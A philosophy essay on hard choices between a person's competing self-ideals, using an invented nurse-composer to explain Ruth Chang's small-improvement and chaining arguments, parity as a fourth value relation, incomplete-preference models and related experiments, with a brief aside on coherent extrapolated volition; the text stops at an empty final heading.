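# Hard choices and parity between a person's competing ideals of who to become

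## Two ideals in one person

Most people have an ideal of the kind of person they would like to be, and many have more than one. These ideals are usually compatible, but sometimes a person sincerely wants to be two different kinds of person and can become only one of them. Existentialists in the 1940s treated this conflict as a question about freedom. Value theorists, who study what it means for one thing to be better than another, treat it as a question about comparison, and moral psychologists ask how it affects a person's will. It also comes up in work on artificial intelligence, since anyone who designs a machine to do what people want must decide what it should do for someone whose ideals conflict.

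Ana, an invented example, is a thirty-year-old nurse who wants to devote herself to the sick and, just as sincerely, to composing. She has worked on wards and written music for years, so she knows what both demand. She has talked to older nurses and older composers, and her teachers have told her frankly how good she is. Her options are S, the life she would give to the sick, and M, the life she would give to music. An option is a course she could actually take, described fully enough to include what she would become by taking it.

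Each option corresponds to a self-ideal, a conception of the kind of person Ana sincerely wishes to be. A self-ideal differs from a wish to have or do something. Ana would like to own a better piano and to hear an orchestra play a piece of hers, but someone else could arrange both without making her the composer she wishes to be.

In *Social Morality and Individual Ideal*, P. F. Strawson (1961) wrote that people make themselves "pictures of ideal forms of life" and that these pictures conflict. His examples include devotion to the service of others, contemplation and retreat, action and power, and the cultivation of a taste for luxury. The same person may find different pictures compelling at different times, even from one hour to the next, depending on age, recent reading or physical state. Ana's conflict is steadier. If she wanted S after a good shift and M after a good concert, a friend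 might reasonably tell her to wait until the mood passed, but she wants both even on an ordinary day.

Strawson considered two ways of playing the conflict down, and both apply to Ana. One might say that her two pictures are parts of a single composite ideal, in which each has its proper place. He thought that people with such a harmonious ideal were rarer than we pretend, and that describing them is in any case describing a different situation. Alternatively, one might point out that people's lives are much more uniform than their imaginations, so one ideal usually dominates in practice. Strawson granted this, but it settles little for Ana. Nursing has dominated her working life for years, and her question is whether it should have.

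### Why not both?

The obvious advice to Ana is to nurse part-time and compose on her free days, and plenty of people live well that way. Logi Gunnarsson's *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation* (2014) catalogues the ways a person can respond to a conflict between two ways of living, and several of them fit this advice. Ana might construct a third life that keeps some of what drew her to nursing and some of what drew her to music, and embrace it either without regret or while still feeling the loss of what it leaves out. She might pursue nursing and composing as two separate projects and stop asking which she favours overall. Or she might pursue them separately and keep asking without ever getting an answer, a response Gunnarsson defends as sometimes the only way for a person to be true to herself.

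None of these makes Ana the person she pictured in either ideal. Both ideals involve *giving herself* to something, and a half-time composer with a half-time ward job has given herself to neither, at least as Ana understands the phrase. The mixed life may be a good one, perhaps even the best one open to her. But it is a further option with its own merits, and we can suppose that she has considered it and still wants to know about S and M.

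Ana's conflict is mild by Gunnarsson's standard. He reserves the word "ambivalence" for inherent conflicts, in which one way of life promotes certain values and the other works against them. His main example extends the film *Donnie Brasco*, about an FBI agent who goes undercover in the Mafia and comes to value the criminal life it is his job to fight. Ana's conflict is contingent, in his terms, because composing does not work against the care of the sick. She is short of hours and energy, and with two lifetimes she could perhaps become both people. This makes it easier to ask how the two lives compare, because she can choose either one without condemning the other.

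### The improved nursing life

A third life, S+, improves on S in one way. The ward has more staff, so Ana has longer with each patient. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) calls the standard used in a comparison its "covering consideration". Here the standard is how good the life is for Ana, and by that standard she ranks S+ above S without hesitation. But she finds S+ no easier to compare with M than S was. S+ seems to her neither better nor worse than M.

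The improvement has to count by the same standard as the original comparison. Chang objects to versions of such examples that sweeten an option with a dollar or a beach holiday, since that may bring in a value that was irrelevant to the original comparison. The improvement also has to be big enough for Ana to be sure it is an improvement. If one extra nurse on the ward leaves her in doubt, the example can use three.

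Ana is comfortable with her three judgments, but they seem odd together. If S and M were exactly equally good, any real improvement in S should make it better than M. In Ana's judgment, it does not. So when she says that neither life is better, she does not seem to mean that they are equally good.

### Sartre's student

Unlike Ana, who is invented, the most famous example in the literature is real, by its author's account. In *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, Jean-Paul Sartre (1946) described a pupil who had come to him for advice during the war. The young man's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and he wanted badly to avenge him. His father had quarrelled with his mother and leaned towards collaborating with the Germans. His mother lived alone with him, and he was her one consolation. He could leave for England and join the Free French, who were still fighting Germany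 from abroad, or stay with her. He knew that his leaving, and perhaps his death, would plunge her into despair.

What he did for his mother would certainly help her to live, but his efforts to fight might come to nothing. He might wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way, or reach England or Algiers and spend the war filling in forms in an office. Sartre also described the student as hesitating between two kinds of morality, one of sympathy and personal devotion, the other wider in scope and more open to dispute.

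Neither Christian doctrine nor Kant's ethics settled the student's choice. Under Christian doctrine he should love his neighbour and take the harder road, but it was unclear whether his neighbour was his mother or his countrymen, and which road was harder. Under Kant's ethics he should treat people as ends and never merely as means. If he stayed, he would treat his mother as an end but risk using the people fighting on his behalf as means; if he went, he would treat them as ends but risk using his mother as a means. He finally proposed to go by feeling, and to stay if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her. Sartre answered that nobody can measure such a love before acting on it, and told him that he was free and must choose.

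The student and Ana have a good deal in common. Each can see the reasons for both courses, and each will become a different person depending on what they do. But the student's case is messier. He lacks facts that would matter to him, such as whether he would ever reach a battlefield, and other people have claims on him. Strawson separated a person's ideals from morality in a minimal sense, meaning the demands that a society or group makes on people because they belong to it or hold some position in it. A son has duties to his mother, and a citizen in wartime may have duties to his country, so the student has to ask what he owes as well as whom he wishes to be. Suppose that nobody depends on Ana in this way, that she has made no promises, and that the hospital can hire another nurse, so she has only her ideals to consider.

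### Difficulties of other kinds

Three familiar kinds of difficulty can look like Ana's from the outside. The first is temptation. After a twelve-hour shift she often wants to lie on the sofa more than she wants to write music. That is a preference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) includes preferring mangoes to peaches among the states of mind that philosophers group together as desires. At the same moment, Ana wishes that she wanted to write. Harry Frankfurt introduced the term "second-order desire" for a desire to have a certain desire. He also distinguished the stronger case in which a person wants that desire to be the one that moves her to act. Ana's wish is of this stronger kind, because she wants the urge to compose to get her off the sofa.

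Ana's desire for the sofa has no such backing. She would take a harmless pill that removed her craving for it on working evenings. She would refuse one that removed her wish to compose or to look after the sick, because she wants to keep those wishes. The test is rough, since Strawson's list of ideals includes the cultivation of luxury. Some people might have a self-ideal that includes the comfort of a good sofa, and for them the evening would involve a conflict of ideals. The distinction depends on whether the person endorses the desire. Gunnarsson similarly holds that a person is ambivalent only if both courses are of fundamental importance to them, and that a brute desire for each is not enough.

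If Ana hesitated because she did not know whether she had any talent, a good teacher's verdict might resolve the difficulty. Chang sets aside choices that are hard only because the chooser lacks information or cannot work out which option is best. The stipulation that Ana is well informed likewise rules out missing information as the source of her difficulty. It means that she has learned what she can and is not hesitating for lack of a particular fact she could look up. At thirty, she still cannot know how forty years of either life would turn out, and some deeper ignorance could still be part of her difficulty. Chang thinks ignorance is perhaps the most widely accepted explanation of hard choices in general, but she rejects it.

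Other choices are merely painful. Chang's example is cutting off one's arm to save one's life, which is dreadful even though it is clearly the better option. Ana might one day conclude that M is the better life for her and still find it hard to act because she dreads telling the ward.

What remains fits Chang's description of a hard choice, which has three parts. One option is better in some relevant respects, the other is better in other relevant respects, and neither seems to be at least as good as the other overall. Ana does not lack reasons. A reason is a fact that counts in favour of an option: that she can calm a frightened patient is a reason for S, and that certain music will exist only if she writes it is a reason for M. She has a long list on each side, and the lists do not add up to a verdict. Waking up one morning with a preference for M would not obviously supply one either.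 A preference is a state of Ana's mind, whereas the claim that M is the better life for her is something she could be wrong about. (The gap narrows if one thinks that what is good for a person depends, in the end, on what she would prefer under suitable conditions.)

### The two questions

It is natural to think that, before Ana makes up her mind, either S is better, or M is, or they are equally good, and she has not found out which. Chang denies that these are the only possibilities, and holds that Ana can give herself a new reason by committing to one of the lives. Strawson's essay may also seem to tell against the natural view, but it concerns outlooks on life in general. He called the ethical a region "where there are truths but no truth", and illustrated it with a failed meeting of minds between Bertrand Russell and D. H. Lawrence. He thought that a spectator who understands both men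 may say that Russell is right and speaks for civilisation, and also that Lawrence is right and speaks for life, and that it would be absurd to hope to reconcile them. Such a spectator might still know which of the two he would be better off living like. Ana's question is of that narrower sort, so Strawson's remark does not answer it.

Suppose, then, that there is no such fact until she commits. What could a system find by extrapolating her volition? Her extrapolated volition is what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wished she were. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a very powerful AI should work this out for humankind and act on it where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

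The clause about being more the person she wished she were is hard to apply to Ana, because she has two ideals of who to become. Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of difficulty, writing that uncertainty about what kind of person to be may affect hundreds or millions of other decisions. If more knowledge and thought would lead Ana to favor one ideal, she could learn something about herself from a system that predicted this. If she would still face S and M as she does now, however much she learned and thought, the system could report that or try to predict which life she would commit to. It is not obvious that a correct prediction would show that this life was better for her, or that the prediction could replace making the commitment herself.

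## Incommensurable and incomparable options

Chang calls options *incommensurable* when no common unit measures them and *incomparable* when no relation of comparative value holds between them. People often confuse the two when they say that there is no use comparing Ana's two possible lives because nobody can measure nursing against music. If the lives are only incommensurable, Ana may still be able to rank them.

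### Ranking without a unit

In *Hard Choices*, Chang compares what a slice of apple pie contributes to a person's well-being with what a lifetime achievement contributes. No unit measures both, yet the achievement clearly contributes more. Units are missing even when the things compared are very similar. Apple pie with whipped cream may taste better than apple pie without it, but hardly anyone believes it gives 1.43 more units of pleasure. Ana also ranked S+ above S without using a unit.

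Philosophers who defend incommensurability usually argue that some goods, such as human life or love, have a special status that keeps them off the scale we use for commodities. Chang imagines a parent for whom one child is worth twenty beach holidays and a more troublesome child only ten. A parent who refuses to assign such values can still be sure that either child matters more than a holiday. Ana may likewise refuse to measure the value of a string quartet in hours of patient care. But if the musical life available to her meant writing jingles for a firm she despised, she would immediately rank S above it.

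Not everyone uses these words as Chang does. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote of incommensurability in hard cases, and *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) follows a similar usage. In one of its examples, a consumer chooses between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but depending on her preferences, she may still be exactly indifferent between the two bundles.

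### Better in what respect?

Ana's covering consideration is how good each life would be for her, and without one her comparison would be incomplete. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, points out that it is incomplete to say only that Mozart is better than Michelangelo, since Mozart might be better at chess, at spelling or in creativity. "Better than" therefore relates two items and a covering consideration. S probably wins easily if the covering consideration is how much pain Ana relieves, but M wins if it is the music she leaves behind.

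Chang argues that a covering consideration can be a bare list, in reply to the objection that a choice is hard precisely because nothing combines all the considerations in play. "Goodness as a career" may stand for nothing more than the salary, the interest of the work, the company and the time left for family, and one can still judge a particular career as a janitor worse by that list than one as a philosopher. This makes it easy to find a covering consideration, but a list is of limited help to Ana because it fixes which things count without fixing how much each counts. Two people could agree on the list and disagree about S and M.

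Some pairs cannot be compared because the covering consideration does not apply to both items. The number four is neither tastier nor less tasty than a fried egg, because numbers have no taste. *Hard Choices* calls such pairs noncomparable. Goodness as a life for Ana applies to both S and M, so noncomparability does not explain her difficulty.

### The small-improvement argument

Ana's three judgments about S, S+ and M are the premises of what Chang calls the small-improvement argument. With respect to goodness as a life for Ana, it runs:

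1. S is neither better nor worse than M.
2. S+ is better than S.
3. S+ is not better than M.
4. Therefore S and M are not equally good.
5. Therefore S is not better than M, not worse than M, and not equally as good as M.

The step to line 4 relies on what Chang calls the Substitutability of Equality, the principle that if two items are equally good in some respect, either can replace the other in any comparison in that respect. If S and M were equally good, we could replace S with M in "S+ is better than S" to get "S+ is better than M", which contradicts line 3. Similarly, if two coins weigh the same, adding a gram to one makes it heavier than the other.

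Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, maintain that the argument needs no such principle because elementary logic is enough. But they write "equally good" with the identity sign, and logic allows substitution only between names for the same thing. Two equally good lives would still be different lives, so the argument does need the principle, which is a claim about value, although a very plausible one.

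The conclusion also doesn't show that the options are incomparable. That follows only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare, a claim Chang calls the Trichotomy Thesis. She rejects it and holds that options such as Ana's may instead be on a par.

Ana's preferences are not circular, since she has ranked only one pair, S and S+. Her judgments may still look inconsistent, and philosophers often describe them as a failure of transitivity. Messerli and Reuter (2017) write in *Hard Cases of Comparison* that anyone who accepts all three premises reasons intransitively. But only the relation "neither better nor worse" fails to be transitive here. It holds between S and M and between M and S+, but not between S and S+. The relation "neither an ancestor nor a descendant" is not transitive either. It holds between you and your cousin and between your cousin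 and your mother, but not between you and your mother.

Parts of the argument predate its name. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage used similar premises as a behavioural test for telling preference from indifference, not to show that any options were incomparable. According to *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa offered the first version of the argument itself in 1974. He started with two options between which a person has no preference in terms of utility, and added some other value, such as justice, to one of them. De Sousa applied the argument to attitudes. Raz applied it to rational judgments in 1986 to establish incomparability, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong extended it to conflicts between moral requirements in 1988.

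Chang also gives an abstract version, which does not require judging any particular pair. Adapted to Ana, it starts with a long row of nursing lives that differ only in how much time she has for each patient, each with one minute more than the last. The life with the most time is plainly better than M, and the life with the least is plainly worse. Suppose that a single minute is never enough to take a nursing life from being worse than M to being better than M. Then at least one life in the row is neither better nor worse than M. That life cannot be exactly as good as M either, because then a life with half a minute more per patient would be better than M and a life with half a minute less would be worse. Those two lives are only one minute apart, which contradicts the supposition. The reasoning resembles the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap, but Chang argues separately that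 it does not depend on vague words in the same way.

### Objections to the premises

One may object that more time with each patient makes S a better *nursing* life, but that it does not follow that S is a better life for Ana. If so, the covering consideration has shifted between the premises and the argument rests on an equivocation. Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner raised this objection with Chang about a lawyer's career with an extra $1,000 in salary, which they thought might be better only as a legal career. She replied by running the argument inside the narrower consideration. If neither a career in public interest law nor one in corporate law is better as a legal career, it still does not follow that the first would be the better legal career with an extra $1,000.

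The same reply applies to Ana. Suppose she were choosing between a hospice and an emergency department, and neither seemed to her the better nursing life. Longer visits would make the hospice a better nursing life than it was, but she might still not think it better than the emergency department. She can also reply directly in the original case, because she wants to give herself to the sick, and time with them is part of what would make S good for her.

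Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza raised a different objection in 2010, claiming that the argument's two main premises conflict, so that nobody should accept both. They counted a version of the substitution principle that applies to preferences among the core premises. A conflict might arise because Ana's judgments gain some of their plausibility from the thought that small changes need not tip a comparison, whereas the principle requires that any improvement, however small, tips a comparison between equals. Carlson (2011), in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued*, replied that modifying one of the premises can avoid the conflict.

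Thomas Raleigh's *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* argues that the same judgments can instead be used against the substitution principle. If one of the three standard relations must hold between S and M, then they are equally good, because Ana's first judgment rules out the other two. But S+ is better than S and not better than M, so equally good options cannot always replace each other in comparisons. Raleigh concludes that the argument from small improvement doesn't help someone who has no independent reason to give up one principle and keep the other.

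There is some independent reason to accept the principle in Ana's case, since it is hard to say what "equally good" means if something could be better than one of two equally good things without being better than the other. The principle is less secure for preferences, because people fail to notice small differences. Someone may be indifferent between neighbouring cups in a row, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, and still prefer the last cup to the first. Ana can guard against this by making the improvement larger. If S+ exceeds S by more than twice the smallest difference she can notice, she must be able to tell M apart from at least one of them. An objector could still say that she compares nursing with music less finely than she compares wards, but that would explain her case by ignorance. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, and Gustafsson (2013) argue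 instead that the comparisons may have no definite answer.

### Do people make these judgments?

Most of this literature relied on philosophers' own intuitions as evidence that anyone judges as Ana does. Messerli and Reuter tested these intuitions on people recruited online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They asked 99 participants to imagine a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as an artist, and 42 answered that neither was better. When the legal career came with two additional holidays, 33 of the 42 still said neither was better. A separate group of 97 compared careers at two successful law firms in New York. Of the 92 who at first called neither better, 78 chose one firm once it offered the extra holidays.

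A second study used smaller stakes, with a dollar as the improvement. One group compared a weekly outing with friends to weekly sport, and another compared two fitness clubs. About 60% of those who had favoured neither friends nor sport still favoured neither when a dollar was added to one option, while 77% of those who had favoured neither club chose the one that came with the dollar.

The argument also requires that the improved option be better than the original. Of the 33 people who stayed undecided between law and art, only 20 ranked the legal career with extra holidays above the same career without them. So about a fifth of the original 99 made all three of Ana's judgments, as did roughly one in six people in the study of friends and sport. Many of the others preferred one option from the start. The argument needs only some pairs and some people, so these results don't refute it, but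 only a minority in each study shared Ana's position.

Thirteen people declined to say that two extra holidays made a career better, which remains puzzling. Reuter and Messerli followed this up by asking 151 participants to name their own pairs of drinks, events or courses of study, then telling them of a 5% discount on one of the two. Among those still undecided after the discount, 6 of 21 ranked the discounted drink above the same drink at full price. The figures were 3 of 14 for events and 17 of 29 for courses of study. Yet when the researchers asked a new group only to compare the discounted option with the same option at full price, between 85% and 91% preferred the discount. People who have just weighed two very different things seem to stop counting a small benefit as an improvement.

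Reuter and Messerli think that the importance of the choice explains the difference between courses and drinks. To isolate the effect of importance, they asked 161 people to choose between living in two countries, for either one year or 25, with an extra dollar a week in one of them. Among those who found the choice hard, 13 of 39 ranked the country with the dollar above the same country without it for a one-year stay, and 22 of 42 did for a 25-year stay. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.084). A dollar a week is also a poor substitute for the improvement in Ana's example, because it hardly affects how good a country is to live in and many people would not notice it. A participant who disregards the dollar could consistently agree with Ana that a properly staffed ward is better than an understaffed one.

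Some philosophers proposed another mark of hard cases, that we would toss a coin between equally good options but not in a hard case. Reuter and Messerli found no such difference. Tossing a coin between courses of study seemed appropriate to 15 of the 29 people who found the choice hard and to 14 of the 25 who did not. The stakes mattered more: 62 of 83 would accept a toss for one year abroad, and 39 of 78 for 25 years. But a poll of what people accept cannot refute Chang's claim that a coin toss is in fact inappropriate in a hard case.

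### Incomplete preferences

Economists approach the same phenomenon through preferences. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Standard theory assumes completeness, but in 1962 Robert Aumann described how to do without it. In his model a person has a whole set U of utility functions instead of one, and she ranks one gamble at least as high as another only if all of them agree:

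p ≽ q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U

In a simplified version with invented numbers, each of Ana's possible lives gets a score for care and a score for music. She gives care a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 and music the rest, but has no exact weight within that range.

| Life | Care, music | Total if care weighs 0.4 | Total if care weighs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 10, 2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
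| S+ | 11, 2 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| M | 2, 10 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

S+ beats S whatever the weight. Both S and S+ lose to M at one end of the range of weights and beat it at the other, so she ranks neither against M. Her three judgments are therefore consistent. In a related model by Truman Bewley, the person has one utility function and a range of probabilities, so her beliefs are imprecise but her tastes are precise.

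Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, looked for incompleteness in an online experiment with over 1,300 participants. The gambles depended on Merriam-Webster's word of the day. One paid $2 if the word three days later was a verb and $14 if it was not. Participants could say that they were indifferent, or skip a comparison if they did not know how to rank the gambles. If the experimenter picks a gamble at random when someone skips, people may skip because they like randomising. Nielsen and Rigotti instead used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, and paid them according to what the estimate predicted they would choose in a question they never saw, so nobody had a reason to answer a question on which they had no view.

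In Nielsen and Rigotti's main sample, 39% of participants skipped at least one comparison, but participants skipped only about 3% of all comparisons. When they had to choose every time, their choices violated transitivity far more often. Between the two rounds, 95% of participants reversed at least one clear preference. Nielsen and Rigotti read this as indirect evidence of incompleteness, though they grant that some reversals may be errors. In a treatment with more complex and ambiguous options, 76% skipped at least one comparison.

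Most relevant to Ana, Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people skip comparisons mainly because their tastes are imprecise, and that giving such people more information would be a waste. Among participants who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% skipped a comparison, compared with 36% of those who were sure. Telling people the exact probability left the share about the same. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found that about half of their participants fitted a version of Bewley's model, in which beliefs are imprecise, and they ruled out mistakes as the explanation. Both kinds of imprecision probably occur.

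Experimenters have found similar patterns with other methods. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports an experiment in which people could put off choosing. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences described most of those who deferred better than standard rational choice did. This gives some support to keeping transitivity and dropping completeness when describing how people choose, though it cannot show which of them a reasonable person ought to keep. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) worked out which choices broad classes of complete preferences could produce. They found that participants whose choices departed from standard expected utility often made choices that even these preferences could not produce. They trace deliberate randomising to indifference, hedging and an inability to rank.

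These gambles differ greatly from a choice between two ideals. A participant who skips a question reports something about her own preferences, whereas Ana makes a claim about which life is good for her. A skipped question also does not show why the person could not rank the options. She would skip it if the options were incomparable or on a par, or if she had a preference she had not discovered.

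Messerli and Reuter tried to separate incomparability from looser kinds of comparison. They asked 71 people who had judged careers in law and architecture to be neither better nor worse how many extra days of holiday would persuade them to take one of the two. They reasoned that if the careers were incomparable, only the appeal of the holidays could sway anyone, so people who cared more about holidays should need fewer. The average answer was about nine days, and people's answers were almost unrelated to how much they valued holidays (r = −0.07). Messerli and Reuter took this as evidence that the careers were roughly comparable. But the scale ran from 0 to 21 days, so participants could not answer that no number would be enough. And a participant who was simply unsure which career she preferred could have answered nine days as easily as one who found the careers roughly comparable.

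## Parity as a fourth relation

Many philosophers would conclude from Ana's judgments that her two lives are incomparable. Chang thinks they have overlooked a relation, being *on a par*. In her view, two things on a par are just as comparable as they would be if one were better than the other.

In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang uses a story to answer the suspicion that this dispute is only about words, since Ana's two lives are incomparable by definition if "incomparable" simply means "neither better, nor worse, nor equally good". Two communities live on opposite banks of a river. People on one bank believe that of any two comparable things, one must be better, while people on the other believe that things can also be equally good. An angler from the second bank tells one from the first that their fish are equally good. The angler from the first bank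 is perplexed, because he thinks that if neither fish is better, nobody can compare them. The other asks him to imagine an exact duplicate of his own fish. He can obviously compare those two, and neither is better.

Most people will think that the perplexed angler was mistaken, not just that he used a word differently. If so, our ordinary idea of comparing things does not come with a fixed list of possible results, and someone who believes in only three relations could be making the same kind of mistake. The story is a reason to take Chang's proposal seriously, but it does little to show that parity exists. It is very hard to deny that a fish and its duplicate are equally good, and nobody has found an example that makes parity as obvious.

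Chang also cannot define parity as whatever is left when the other three relations fail. In *The Possibility of Parity*, she separates positive relations, such as "better than", which describe how two things relate, from negative ones, such as "not worse than", which describe only how they do not. Two things are comparable if some positive relation holds between them. "Neither better, nor worse, nor equally good" is negative and also applies to incomparable things, so she has to give a positive account of parity as well.

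### Differences with size but no direction

Her explanation begins with the *evaluative difference* between two things, meaning how they differ in whatever respect we are comparing them. If there is no such difference, not even a difference of zero, the things are incomparable. If there is one, we can ask whether it favours either thing and whether its size is zero.

The examples in *Hard Choices* are about taste. The difference in tastiness between lemon sorbet and a saucer of mud favours the sorbet and is clearly not zero. The difference between the sorbet and itself is zero and favours neither. You may find that the difference between the sorbet and a slice of apple pie also favours neither, since both are delicious. Yet it doesn't seem to be zero, because one is tart and refreshing and the other is sweet and comforting. Chang holds that these two desserts are on a par.

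| How A compares with B | Does the difference favour one of them? | Is its size greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | Yes, A | Yes |
| A is worse | Yes, B | Yes |
| A and B are equally good | No | No |
| A and B are on a par | No | Yes |

Weight has no counterpart to parity, because if two bags differ in weight, one is heavier. Chang suspects that parity seems puzzling because we picture every comparison as a weighing, although nobody has shown that justice, love or beauty has the structure of weight. Distance is a more helpful picture, because two towns can be thirty kilometres apart without either being higher. Chang borrows a similar image from the philosopher Adam Morton, who drew value relations as a diamond with better things higher up. Morton used the diamond's width to represent incomparability, while Chang uses it to represent parity.

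We can often rank differences by size without measuring them in units. The difference in creativity between Mozart and Michelangelo is plausibly smaller than the difference between Mozart and a very bad sculptor. Ana might similarly judge that S is further from a life of writing jingles than from M.

A sceptic will suspect that the "size" of the difference between S and M only measures how unlike they are. Nursing is unlike composing, but Chang accepts that unlike things can be equally good. In her example, you might equally enjoy coffee with a splash of whiskey and coffee with chocolate, so that any improvement in one would make it the more enjoyable. We can tell that S and M are not like the two coffees because a real improvement in S fails to make it better than M. But then Ana's reason to believe that the difference between her two lives is more than zero comes from the small-improvement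 argument. Chang's table gives her a way to describe that result, but not a second reason to believe it.

*Hard Choices* also gives a sufficient condition for parity. Two things are on a par if they are qualitatively very different in the relevant respect and yet in the same neighbourhood of value overall. A thimbleful of sorbet is very different from a generous slice of pie, but the pie is plainly better, so they aren't in the same neighbourhood. A proper bowl of sorbet would be in the same neighbourhood as the pie. Chang compares this to marking essays. Two essays can both deserve a B, one because it is original but undeveloped, the other because it is well written but only repeats what the class covered.

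Chang points out in a note that one of two B essays may still be better than the other. She replies that we have then drawn the neighbourhood too roughly and should switch to B-plus and B-minus. This makes the condition hard to use as a test. On her account, things are in the same neighbourhood when the difference between them favours neither, so Ana would already have to know that neither life is better before she could place them together. Chang presents the condition as a way of making parity intuitive and grants that it needs more detail before it can cover every case. It does fit Ana well, since she thinks both lives would be very good for her, and they are good in very different ways.

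### The chaining argument

The argument that Ana's lives are comparable at all has to come from elsewhere. Chang's main one, in *The Possibility of Parity*, is about artists. She supposes that with respect to creativity Mozart is neither better nor worse than Michelangelo and that they are not equally good. She then invents Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor, and imagines a series of sculptors between him and Michelangelo. The argument runs:

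1. None of "more creative", "less creative" and "equally creative" holds between Mozart and Michelangelo.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is far more creative.
3. A series of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, in which each differs from the next by a small change in a single respect of creativity.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next.
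5. Therefore Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.
6. Therefore two things can be comparable although none of the three familiar relations holds between them.

Line 4 applies what Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle, according to which a small change in one respect cannot make two very different but comparable things incomparable. Ana could build such a series by starting with the jingle-writing life, which she ranks below S, and improving it one feature at a time until it became M. If no single improvement could make the life incomparable with S, then S and M are comparable.

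Chang's argument relies on the principle that comparability survives small changes. This is weaker than assuming that comparability is transitive, which would make Mozart comparable with Michelangelo because each is comparable with Talentlessi. Someone who thinks that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable has good reason to reject transitivity. Chang also doesn't need every sculptor in the series to be better overall than the one before, since a little more of one good quality can spoil the balance of a life or a body of work.

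### Objections to the small steps

Chang restricts the principle in line 4 because it fails where a rule, rather than a weighing of considerations, determines what is comparable. Suppose that nobody can compare one person's well-being with another's, as many economists came to believe in the 1930s. We might still call one state of society better than another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off, and call the states incomparable if each is better for somebody. Take two people whose well-being is 10 and 9 in one state and 9 and 10 in another. By this rule the states are incomparable. But if the 9 in the second state rises to 10, that state becomes better than the first, so a small change in one respect has made the states comparable.

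So the chaining argument covers only cases in which we can trade the relevant considerations off against each other, and Chang leaves us to settle case by case which those are. There is some evidence that Ana's case is one. The jingle-writing life has more composing than S but less care. If she could rank lives only when one was at least as good as the other in both respects, she couldn't rank these two. But she ranks S higher without hesitation, so she must be accepting less composing in exchange for more care.

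The series in line 3 might also not exist, because enough small changes of one kind can bring in a value of a new kind, a thought Chang associates with Hegel. She imagines raising a lawyer's salary little by little from $82,000, then the median income in the United States, to $515,600, the average for the richest one per cent of households. At some point the lawyer joins the upper class, which may matter to how good the career is. A step that adds a new value is no longer a small change in a single respect. Chang answers that this doesn't seem to happen between Talentlessi and Michelangelo, and that she needs only one such series. Where it does happen, one can sometimes give the earlier members of the series a small amount of the new value. One can also shorten the series by improving one item and worsening the other until the two are clearly comparable.

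The most damaging objection is that line 4 relies on vagueness. A person with one pound is not rich, and one more pound never makes someone rich, so by repeating that step we could prove that a millionaire is not rich. Philosophers call this puzzle a sorites, or heap, paradox, and the chaining argument has the same form. Chang replies that the form is harmless in itself. Zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number always gives another, so every number we reach in this way is natural, which nobody disputes. She adds that "comparable", unlike "rich", does not seem to come in degrees, though she is not sure that this settles the matter. So she mainly argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative".

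Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, points out that this last argument addresses only one way vagueness could come in. Perhaps Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely incomparable, and the borderline cases are sculptors further down the series, between those clearly worse than Mozart and those clearly incomparable with him. Line 4 would then seem as compelling as it does now, for the same reason that one more pound never seems to make anyone rich, but it would still lead to a false conclusion.

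If the boundary is instead sharp, a single small improvement does take some sculptor from being worse than Mozart to being incomparable with him. Line 4 denies this, so anyone who believed in a sharp boundary would reject that line. Elson concludes that the argument is either a sorites or idle because it depends entirely on a defence of line 4. He doesn't claim to have shown that parity is false. He also can't claim that the argument must have gone wrong somewhere, as one can with the poor millionaire, because it isn't obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

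I think the objection is decisive against using the argument to persuade someone who believes in incomparability. Believers in parity need a boundary too, because if we improve Talentlessi step by step, he must at some point stop being less creative than Mozart and start being on a par with him. Chang can allow small changes to matter there, since her principle only rules out a small change that makes comparable things incomparable. But once we accept that a small change can end one relation and begin another, it is less surprising that a small change might make two things incomparable.

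### How things on a par behave

Whatever one thinks of the chaining argument, the relation Chang describes has logical properties that Ana's three lives illustrate. Parity is symmetric, so if S is on a par with M, then M is on a par with S. It is irreflexive, meaning that nothing is on a par with itself, because the difference between S and itself is zero, which makes S exactly as good as itself. Like "neither better nor worse", it is not transitive, since S+ and S are both on a par with M, but S+ is better than S.

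These properties distinguish parity from the familiar relations. "Better than" is transitive and never holds in both directions. "Equally good" is also transitive, and it holds between each thing and itself. Parity also makes "not worse than" non-transitive, since S is not worse than M and M is not worse than S+, yet S is worse than S+. Someone could therefore give up S+ for M, and later M for S, without ever accepting anything worse than what she had, and still end up with a worse life than she started with.

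Suppose a legal career pays better than a philosophical one and the two are on a par in every other respect. In *Hard Choices*, Chang denies that the legal career must therefore be better overall. Being on a par in the other respects is not the same as being equal in them, so the higher salary need not decide the comparison.

### Permissible preferences

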